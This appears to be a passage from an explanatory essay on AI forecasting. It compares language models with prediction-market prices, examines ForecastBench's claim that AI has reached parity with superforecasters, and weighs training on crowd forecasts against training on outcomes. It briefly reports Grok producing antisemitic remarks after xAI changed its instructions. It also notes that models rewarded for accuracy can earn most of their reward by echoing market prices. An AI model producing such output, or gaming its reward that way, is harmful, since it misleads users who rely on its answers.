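In the model, Ocasio-Cortez's price of 20.9% is consistent with an average belief among traders of anywhere from 4% to 37%. The range is so wide because, in the model, traders who barely disagree with the price bet as much as traders who are certain. Real traders usually bet less when they disagree less, which keeps the price much closer to the average belief. Fees and the cost of tying up money until 2028 can also move a price slightly away from the probability.

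A prediction market price is one of the few forecasts with an exact date. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) treats the price on a past day as a human forecast based on the information available then. The price on a model's training cutoff date is the most recent market view that the model could have learned from its training text.

### Forecasts from memory alone

Douven, who combined the forecasts of 15 models, also compared each model's forecasts with its cutoff-matched prices. The study used 254 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and the price comparison used 208 of them. Each question had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The forecasts were closed-book, so the models were given no news or prices. The results for six of the models and for the average of all 15 forecasts are below.

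| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Model's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.362 | 0.222 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 0.347 | 0.204 | 1.71 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 |
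| Average forecast | August 2025 (latest) | 0.266 | 0.132 | 2.01 |

All 15 models did worse than the market price, with ratios from 1.61 to 2.64. A model that had stored the prices and repeated them would have a ratio of 1.

The scores also give a minimum distance between the forecasts and the prices. The square root of a Brier score is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between forecasts and outcomes. A model's distance from the outcomes can't exceed its distance from the prices plus the prices' own distance from the outcomes, so

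distance from the prices ≥ √(model's score) − √(price's score)

This gives at least 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and at least 24 for Gemini Flash-Lite, with the other models in between. None of the 15 models could have been repeating market prices with only small changes, so they did not faithfully inherit those prices here.

A model could still inherit market prices in distorted form. If the price and the true probability are both 60% and the model exaggerates this to 90%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.24 to 0.33, although the forecast depends entirely on the price. A correlation between forecasts and prices would help to detect this, but Douven reports only accuracy. Indirect evidence suggests that the five smallest models were not exaggerating prices. Exaggeration doesn't change which of two events a forecaster considers more likely, and these models gave a true statement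 a higher probability than a false one only 39 to 45% of the time. The prices at their cutoffs scored better than a constant 50%, so they must have favored the correct outcomes on average. The larger models ranked statements correctly 52 to 69% of the time, so they may have exaggerated prices.

The ratios for models with late cutoffs are hard to interpret. By Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff in August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved, so the "price at the cutoff" was usually a closing price, and the comparison mostly tested recall. Closing prices scored 0.098 across the whole set. If closing prices were about as accurate on the 156 resolved questions, the prices of the 52 questions still open must have scored about 0.23, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

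For models with early cutoffs, about a quarter of the markets had no bets by the cutoff. Douven used the opening probability for these, which the market's creator sometimes set after the cutoff. Leaving such markets out lowers Mistral's ratio from 1.80 to 1.50, and the ratios for all 15 models then range from 1.40 to 2.68, so the market's advantage doesn't depend on those markets.

Some of the larger models' apparent skill probably came from temporal leakage, since their training text covered many of the outcomes. On the 208 questions, the average forecast of the five small models, which ran on a local computer, had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of the ten cloud models. The gap shrank to 8.9% on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, because the cloud models' score rose from 0.254 to 0.312 while the small models' score barely changed. Both groups did worse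 on these 94 questions than a constant forecast of 50%.

The models may have failed to inherit Manifold's prices because they never learned them. The price of an obscure question may appear only on its own page, where it keeps changing. But news articles often quote the odds on a presidential nomination, so a model could well repeat those. Short answers may also have hurt the forecasts, since Douven prompted the models to think briefly and limited replies to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

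Closed-book models can forecast future events with some skill. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information. On questions that resolved after the cutoff they set for the training text, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, so the traders may have done much better.

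### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Many forecasts by AI systems use information from outside the training text, and sometimes the prompt includes a market price. Copying that price isn't inheritance from the training text, but it can hide what the model would have forecast without seeing the price.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of this kind, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so a model can't have memorised them. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For Metaculus questions, the crowd forecast serves as the price. On the main leaderboard, the question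 data include the price from ten days before forecasts are due.

ForecastBench reports accuracy as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100

Perfect forecasts score 100, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, because its Brier score is 0.25 and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a difference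 at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16%. These results are compatible with equal skill but can't establish it, because a test with limited data often misses a real difference.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, while AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research suggests that teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with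 time.

Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, a figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). This strongly suggests that GPT-4.5 relied on the prices, but it may still have changed some of them. If the prices had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, random changes of typically 4 points to each price would still leave a correlation of about 0.994. Many ForecastBench prices are near 0 or 100%, and this spread keeps the correlation high even when a model makes meaningful changes to the uncertain ones.

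A Financial Times test gives a clearer example of reliance on a market. It compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI was about as accurate as the market, and its written explanations cited market trackers as a main source. The superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. But a forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one such question by only 0.0064, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year.

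### The copier line

A forecaster's score on market questions means little without knowing what score it would get by repeating the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that score in *The Copier Line*, using ForecastBench's published code and 423,396 resolved forecasts.

On market questions, ForecastBench first subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the price on the day forecasts are due. It then adds a constant, C, which is the market's average score over all the questions, and converts the result to a Brier Index. On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. Anyone who repeats the price from the prompt does slightly worse than the market on the due date, because that price is ten days old. Dominus estimates the difference at 0.0076, so a copier would score

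(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.93

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models scored little better than a constant forecast of 50%. Seeing the price raised their score by more than 16 points, so they evidently used it, but on balance their changes to it made their forecasts worse than an exact copy would have been. Converting the index back to Brier scores, where lower is better, gives about 0.102 for these models and 0.085 for copying the price. Random changes to the price with a typical size of √(0.102 − 0.085), or 13 percentage points, would produce a gap of that size.

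Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. These counts are corrected for the significant results that 527 tests would produce by chance. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better than the price. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because of its high score on mostly the same questions.

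The superforecasters were also given the market price on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. The human benchmark therefore shows how much skilled people can improve on a price rather than how well they forecast without one.

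In several leading anonymous entries, between 41 and 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but this doesn't prove that the systems copied it. Half of all the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100%, where well-informed forecasters would tend to agree anyway. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so Dominus can't tell whether a system used the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached a similar figure from the news. The experiment on the baseline models is stronger evidence, because the same models answered the same questions with and without the price.

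Brier Indexes from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C and lowered the index for any given advantage over the market price.

### What a model can add to the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than a market and still know something that traders don't. One test is to combine the two forecasts. If m is the model's forecast, q the price and w the weight on the model, the combined forecast is

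q + w(m − q)

With y as the outcome, the weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

w = average of (m − q)(y − q) ÷ average of (m − q)²

The numerator is positive when the model's forecasts tend to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome. A model that copies the price and adds random changes would get a weight of about zero, no matter how close its forecasts were to the price. A positive weight therefore suggests that the model's forecasts contain useful information that the price lacks.

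Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, applied this test to a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents search the news and make separate forecasts, then another agent looks into their disagreements. A final adjustment moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. They tested the system on 322 actively traded markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but it still received a weight of 0.33 when combined with the market forecast (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). The combined forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone.

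These figures also show how far the system was from the price. At the best weight, the difference between the two Brier scores equals (1 − 2w) times the average squared distance between the forecasts, so

average squared distance = (0.126 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.044

The system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square difference). On average, the best forecast lay about a third of the way from the market price to the system's forecast.

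Leakage through search could explain some of this weight, since a leaked outcome would also move the model's forecast toward the correct answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained later information. In their tests on ForecastBench questions, correcting for this changed the Brier score by less than 1%, while combining the model's forecast with the market price improved the score by about 4%. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although they tested for it on different questions. The model may also have corrected a consistent bias in the prices instead of finding new facts.

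On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the AIA Forecaster received a much larger weight, 0.87. That looks like strong evidence of independent information, but the score it achieved there matches the version that had seen the price:

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. If the forecasts that scored 0.075 already took the price into account, there was little reason to give it much weight again in the combination. The version with search but no price is more informative because it scored better than the market without a price to copy. But with only 76 questions, that advantage is uncertain.

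Alur and colleagues also ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025, so the outcomes could not have leaked. The system could not see prices or visit the main prediction-market websites. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The market scored 0.111, which is too close to the system's score with search to show which was more accurate on so few questions.

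On 1,750 questions about open markets, the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by 30 percentage points without search and 23 with it. Reading the news therefore moved the forecasts towards the price, which the system was not given. Articles sometimes quote market odds, which may explain part of the movement. But traders and the system were reading about the same events, and this shared evidence would also move the forecasts towards the price.

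Search can also make a model's forecasts follow uninformed opinion. Ye and colleagues let nine open-weight models search old Reddit posts before forecasting 216 Polymarket questions. Search improved the Brier scores of eight models, but it did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and without search the models usually predicted that the song wouldn't. With search, they found fans' enthusiasm and treated it as evidence that the song would succeed.

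*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies bets on which words will come up in company earnings calls. It gives the model the market price as a starting probability and asks it to revise that probability using relevant text. This way of combining a model with a market is more transparent, because the user knows where the starting probability came from and can see how far the model moved it.

### When disagreement with the price pays

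The value of a model's disagreement depends on how much traders already know. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model forecast at five points in a market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed, and never saw the price. They measured accuracy relative to the market as

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

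so a positive figure means that the model did better than the price at that time. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall skill, at −0.07. It scored +0.17 just after markets opened, −0.14 halfway through and −0.83 just before they closed. Early prices may reflect only a few trades, while late prices include almost everything that traders have learned.

Even without search, GPT-5.2 beat Kalshi's opening prices, with a skill of +0.125. In Douven's study, the same model did worse than the market price, with a Brier score 1.66 times as high. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and Kalshi's prices may have been easier to beat just after opening, when the market was less developed.

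Seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was between 40% and 60%, and Claude's skill in that range was +0.30. All ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

Some of the models' success on markets priced near 50% may have required little knowledge of the events. Overall, 73% of the markets resolved "no". If the same was true of these markets, a forecaster who always gave "yes" a probability of 27% would have had a Brier score of 0.197, compared with about 0.25 for the market price. That is a skill of +0.21, close to GPT-5.2's +0.217 with search and not far below Claude's result.

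Lee and colleagues also looked at cases where Claude differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points.

| Market price | Cases | Share in which Claude beat the price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60% | 68 | 80.9% |
| 30 to 40%, or 60 to 70% | 52 | 65.4% |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% |

The last row suggests that Claude had some useful information, despite its poor result. Suppose the price is 5% and Claude answers 30%. Claude's forecast is better only if the event happens, which should be about 5% of the time if the price is accurate. For all prices in that row, the figure should be below 10%, but Claude's was almost 20%. Its doubts about the price were right more often than the market implied, but it moved much too far from the price. A smaller step from 5% towards 30% might have improved on the price, just as a weight of one third on the AIA Forecaster did.

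This evidence is tentative because the cases include repeated forecasts for the same markets, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The models' errors correlated only weakly to moderately with the market's (0.19 to 0.41), so these models were not simply reproducing the prices, which they couldn't see. Averaging Claude's forecasts with those of Kimi K2.5 reduced Claude's disadvantage against the market, but no pair of models beat the market overall.

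### AI forecasters at the end of 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters on standard questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Professionals still held the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten.

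de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also describes a rapid change. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close, and bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and considers the best specialised systems equal or superior to top humans on standard questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

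The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December, so the claim of parity on ForecastBench still depends on human forecasts from 2024. The more recent Metaculus results also tend to support that claim.

Less is known about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that experts still think these systems trail the best superforecasters. Few markets cover conditional questions, so a model usually has no price to copy. That could contribute to the weakness, but the earlier models also seemed to misinterpret the questions.

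Forecasters still underestimate progress in AI, as superforecasters did in 2022. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it solved one of these famous math problems in November.

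## Training models on crowd forecasts or on outcomes

Most models learn published forecasts only as part of their general training text. Some developers also train a model specifically to forecast, and they have to choose a target probability for each event. A crowd target is the probability that traders or forecasters gave before the event, so using one deliberately teaches the model a consensus. An outcome target is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

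### What each target rewards

Let p be the model's probability, q the crowd's probability and y the outcome. With squared error, the two losses are

crowd loss = (p − q)²

outcome loss = (p − y)²

Developers can also use logarithmic losses. The crowd loss is then −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the outcome loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose a market prices an event at 0.2, the model answers 0.4, and the event happens. Training on the crowd loss, which is 0.04, moves the model down towards 0.2. Training on the outcome loss, which is 0.36, moves it up towards 1 and makes it worse if 0.2 was a sound probability.

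Over many questions these mistakes tend to cancel. If 30% of the events priced at 0.2 happen, the average outcome loss is

(p − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest at 0.3, while the crowd loss is still lowest at 0.2. If the model can tell which of these events are more likely than others, outcome training also rewards it for separating them. But if 20% of the events happen and nothing distinguishes them, both targets lead to 0.2. An outcome-trained model can therefore agree with the market without having inherited its view.

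### Noise against bias

The case for crowd targets is that a single outcome is very noisy. Let r be the true frequency of some kind of event and b the crowd's average error about it. After n such questions, the average outcome typically misses r by √(r(1 − r)/n), while the crowd's average still misses it by b. Outcomes become the better guide when

n > r(1 − r) / b²

With r = 0.3, this takes 21 questions if the crowd is off by 10 percentage points, but 525 if it is off by 2. Crowds are often more accurate than the models that would learn from them. In *ForecastGym* (2026), for example, the market's Brier score was 0.176 and the best single model's was 0.217.

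The argument for training on outcomes is that it doesn't pass on the crowd's errors. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe training on prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. But a model trained on prices needn't learn all of these errors. If prices are too high on some questions and too low on similar ones, the model will tend to learn the average, which may be more accurate than the individual prices. Errors that run in the same direction across similar questions, like those in Krestnikov's experiments, won't average out.

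### A thesis in favour of market prices

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, argues for training on market prices. Levy first tested the effect of noise on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One small model was trained on the exact answers and another on random outcomes. For example, an answer of 30 was replaced by 100 with a probability of 30% and by 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for formatting its answers properly, did so 67.5% of the time, so training on random outcomes worked less well than training with no information about the answers.

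Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets, with a news summary for each question. The score was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast and the price, where higher is better. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62. But this score measures how close a forecast is to the price, not to the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to reproduce a market consensus from a news summary, but not whether it forecasts events better than Claude.

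The models that Levy trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. They had different questions, from Manifold and Metaculus, and looked up information in old versions of Wikipedia, so this was not a controlled comparison of training on crowd forecasts with training on outcomes.

A note that Levy added in October 2026 further weakens the comparison. Levy acknowledges that the validation questions were the last 128 in the training run and were not separated in time from the rest, although the model had not yet seen them when it made its forecasts. Levy also reports that 8 of the 1,024 news summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of these were in the main experiment, where they could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, far less than the lead over Claude.

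The most important correction concerns the training method, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several forecasts for each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces severe overconfidence about chance events to this division. A formula in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 20%. With a squared-error reward, the rewards vary four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the division makes each "yes" count for a quarter as much relative to each "no". Training then pushes the forecasts towards odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%, instead of the correct 1 to 4.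 As the forecasts fall, the imbalance grows and pushes them further towards zero.

A price target avoids this problem because a given forecast on a question can earn only one reward, so the division can't change which forecast scores best. Levy's method therefore put outcome training at a disadvantage, and according to the note, this weakens the outcome-based results. Removing the division might not have fixed those models, however, because they answered 50% to everything, which is the opposite of overconfidence.

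### Training on outcomes

Later experiments show that outcome training can work. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions based on news articles, with a logarithmic reward and without the faulty division. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The median of seven forecasts from the original model had a Brier score of 0.239, only slightly better than its single forecasts.

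Much of this gain may have come from making forecasts less extreme. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested the same trained model on 1,614 newer questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. It scored 0.137, against 0.158 for the untrained Qwen3-32B. But the untrained model also scored 0.137 after a standard statistical correction that rescales its forecasts while essentially preserving their order. The gain from training on outcomes did not carry over to questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one (0.258 against 0.238).

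*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives more evidence of better judgment. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with five different rewards, each of which is highest on average when the model gives the true probability. With a squared-error reward, the Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. The chance that the model ranked an event that happened above one that didn't rose from 72.5% to 75.1%, which rescaling its probabilities could not have achieved alone. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. Only 27% of the training questions had resolved "yes", so the models probably learned, in part, how often such questions come true.

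Outcome targets can also leak into the questions. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, and more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on unedited questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a safer method, in which the model forecasts open questions and receives its reward when they resolve.

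Outcome training also doesn't prevent a model from relying on the crowd's forecast if it can see it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for predicting the outcomes of 2,113 Polymarket questions, with the prices hidden. On test questions it scored 0.254, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 but no better than a constant answer of 50%. The crowd did better, at 0.189. When the models could look up prices, all of them, trained or not, moved close to the crowd and scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Prices predict outcomes so well that a model rewarded for accuracy can get most of its reward by repeating them.

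### Learning from both

Developers can combine the targets. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does so for company takeovers, giving the market's probability a weight of 0.3 when a deal is announced and reducing it to zero as the deal nears completion or failure. For a price of 0.2 and an outcome of 1, the initial target would be

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which Dai and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the spread of human forecasts as well as their average. It is a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast, then produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. In its simplest form, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and a mean of α/(α + β). The outcome loss depends only on the mean, so Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 0.6, have the same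 loss of 0.51 if the event happens, although their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points.

Human forecasts supply the missing information about the spread. A second loss measures how far the calibrator's distribution is from a histogram of those forecasts:

Σ h ln(h / b)

where h is the share of human forecasts in each range of probabilities and b is the share that the calibrator puts there. Metaculus provides the forecasts of individual people. For Polymarket, Dai and colleagues used the prices over a market's lifetime, which measure how much the market changed its mind rather than how much traders disagreed.

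The table gives Brier scores on the 1,614 test questions.

| Source of initial forecast | Without calibrator | Trained on outcomes | Trained on outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Training on outcomes produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding human forecasts to the training improved scores by a further 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as scores varied between training runs, though all four models improved. Even without an initial forecast, the calibrator scored 0.140, better than Claude's own forecasts, which suggests that it learned a lot from how such questions usually turn out. The human crowd scored 0.061, but it had access to news from after the models' cutoffs. Dai and colleagues don't report a version trained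 only on human forecasts, so their results can't show which target is better.

The FOReCAst benchmark treats the crowd as the standard of correct confidence. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, took 2,256 Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each. For yes-or-no questions, if P is the final probability that the crowd gave to the answer that proved right, the "gold confidence" is

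1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P)

The gold confidence is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only 0.66 when P is 80% and 0.73 when P is 100%. A model that matched the crowd's 80% exactly would therefore lose points for overconfidence. The crowd's final forecast can also reflect news that appeared long after a model's cutoff. FOReCAst trains no models on its benchmark, but a developer who used the gold confidence as a training target would teach a model something other than the crowd's probabilities.

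### Questions that never resolve

Nobody expects the origin of COVID-19 to be settled by a fixed date, and many historical disputes will never be settled. Training on outcomes can affect a model's credences on such questions only if something it learned from other questions transfers. Crowd estimates can be used directly, since a developer could train a model to give a natural origin a 77% probability, the specialists' average. The model would then match the expert consensus whether or not the survey deserved that much weight as evidence.

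Some evidence suggests that calibration transfers between fields. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 mainly on news outcomes and found that it became better calibrated on a test of obscure facts and two sets of exam questions. Its forecasts on questions running up to 2028 also became more coherent, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training only on mathematics improved calibration on the same test of obscure facts, even though the model got few of the answers right. But in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained to predict confidence in one field gave inconsistent results in others.

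Obscure facts and exam questions have known answers, so these tests mostly measure whether a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong. On a disputed claim, the model has to weigh evidence that experts interpret differently. A general drop in confidence could change its answer without improving how it weighs that evidence. Suppose a model gives a natural origin of COVID-19 a probability of 90%, and outcome training makes it take the square root of its odds. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and the probability falls to 75%. This seems closer to the specialists' view, but the change doesn't come from reassessing the virological evidence.

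A bias toward "no" could transfer in the same way. If training halves the odds of "yes" on every question, a model that gave a natural origin 75% and any other origin 25% will give them 60% and 14%. A negation check would reveal the bias, because the two probabilities would add up to 74% instead of 100%.

Some methods reward answers without using outcomes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps predict other participants' answers. Honest and informative answers score highest under certain assumptions, mainly that all participants have the same prior beliefs, which the paper calls unrealistic. On disputed claims, the method may also reward a mistake that many models learned from the same text, because that mistake helps predict the other models' answers.

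No published study appears to have trained one copy of a model on market prices and another on the outcomes of the same questions, then compared the probabilities they assign to disputed claims about history or science. Such an experiment could show whether the choice of training target changes those probabilities, but not which copy had moved closer to the truth. To help find that out, researchers could train two copies of Talkie, a model whose training text ends in 1930, one on forecasts printed before then and the other on the outcomes. They could then ask both about disputes that were open in 1930 and have since been settled, such as whether the continents move.

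## What this means for people who use AI for advice

Suppose a user has no view about a claim and gives it 50%. They hear that experts put it at 80%, then ask a language model, which also answers 80%. If both estimates started from even odds and were made independently, each multiplies the user's odds by 4, which brings them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the model is repeating the experts, its answer adds no evidence and the user should stay at 80%.

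The error grows with every model the user consults. Someone who asks three models, and treats them as independent of one another and of the experts, reaches odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. The formula for the effective number of forecasters can correct for overlap among the models, but the calculation must also include the experts.

Usually the user doesn't know whether the model is copying. Let c be the chance that it is. Suppose also that an independent adviser gives a true claim 80% four times in five and 20% otherwise, and does the reverse for a false claim. A copier always gives the experts' 80%. The model's answer should then multiply the user's odds by

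[c + 0.8(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

| Chance that the model is copying | Odds multiplied by | User's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 82% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

Even a modest chance of copying removes much of the value of agreement, because a copier agrees every time. Disagreement is more informative. If the model had answered 20%, it couldn't have been copying these experts, and the user should go back to 50%. (It could still have copied another group, or the same experts at an earlier date.)

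People can count the same evidence twice even when a model hasn't inherited its probability from experts. If the model and a panel of experts separately read the same trials, the model's reading is a check on the experts' reasoning, but it adds no new trial evidence.

Users can't see any of this from a number alone, and the reasons a model gives for the number can look independent even when they come from the same papers the specialists read. People also tend to miss the problem when they can see the sources. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that readers were about as convinced by several articles that relied on one primary source as by articles that relied on different ones.

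Users can make a related error when a model gives a probability without a date. Suppose a model trained on text from spring 2026 gives Newsom a 25% chance of the nomination, and Polymarket's current price is 14.6%. A user who treats these as two independent estimates and averages them gets about 20%. But if the 25% is an old market price, today's traders already know it, and the average is less accurate than the current price alone.

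*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of agreement that is hard to interpret. Its author asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and it answered 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The author found this encouraging but noted that the real test would come in 2040. All three forecasts were presumably based on the same record of failed cold vaccines, so their agreement is stronger evidence that 7% is a fair reading of that record than that the record is a good guide to 2040.

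### Should a model follow the consensus?

Most people who ask about a vaccine or a virus can't assess the studies themselves. If experts are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a user's own search independently leads to the right answer on 70%, the user and the experts will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the experts will be right in 79% of those disagreements. A user who overrides the experts whenever the two disagree will be right on 70% of the questions instead of 90%. A model that repeats the experts' answers without saying so would serve this user better than a search engine.

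Hausfather also hopes that language models might bring people back to a shared set of facts. He argues that a search engine returns a range of results and lets users choose, so someone who distrusts vaccines soon finds a page that supports that view. A language model instead gives one answer, which usually reflects leading journals, major newspapers and government reports. He compares this with the decades when large audiences watched the same evening news.

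Hausfather's essay doesn't measure whether people who switch from search to chatbots end up better informed. He also describes a worse outcome, in which models diverge and people choose the one that flatters them. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions to encourage well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, and Grok began producing antisemitic remarks. Hausfather finds some comfort in this, because crude attempts to slant a model can make it useless to businesses. He expects the leading models to stay mainstream and some second-tier models to be more ideological.

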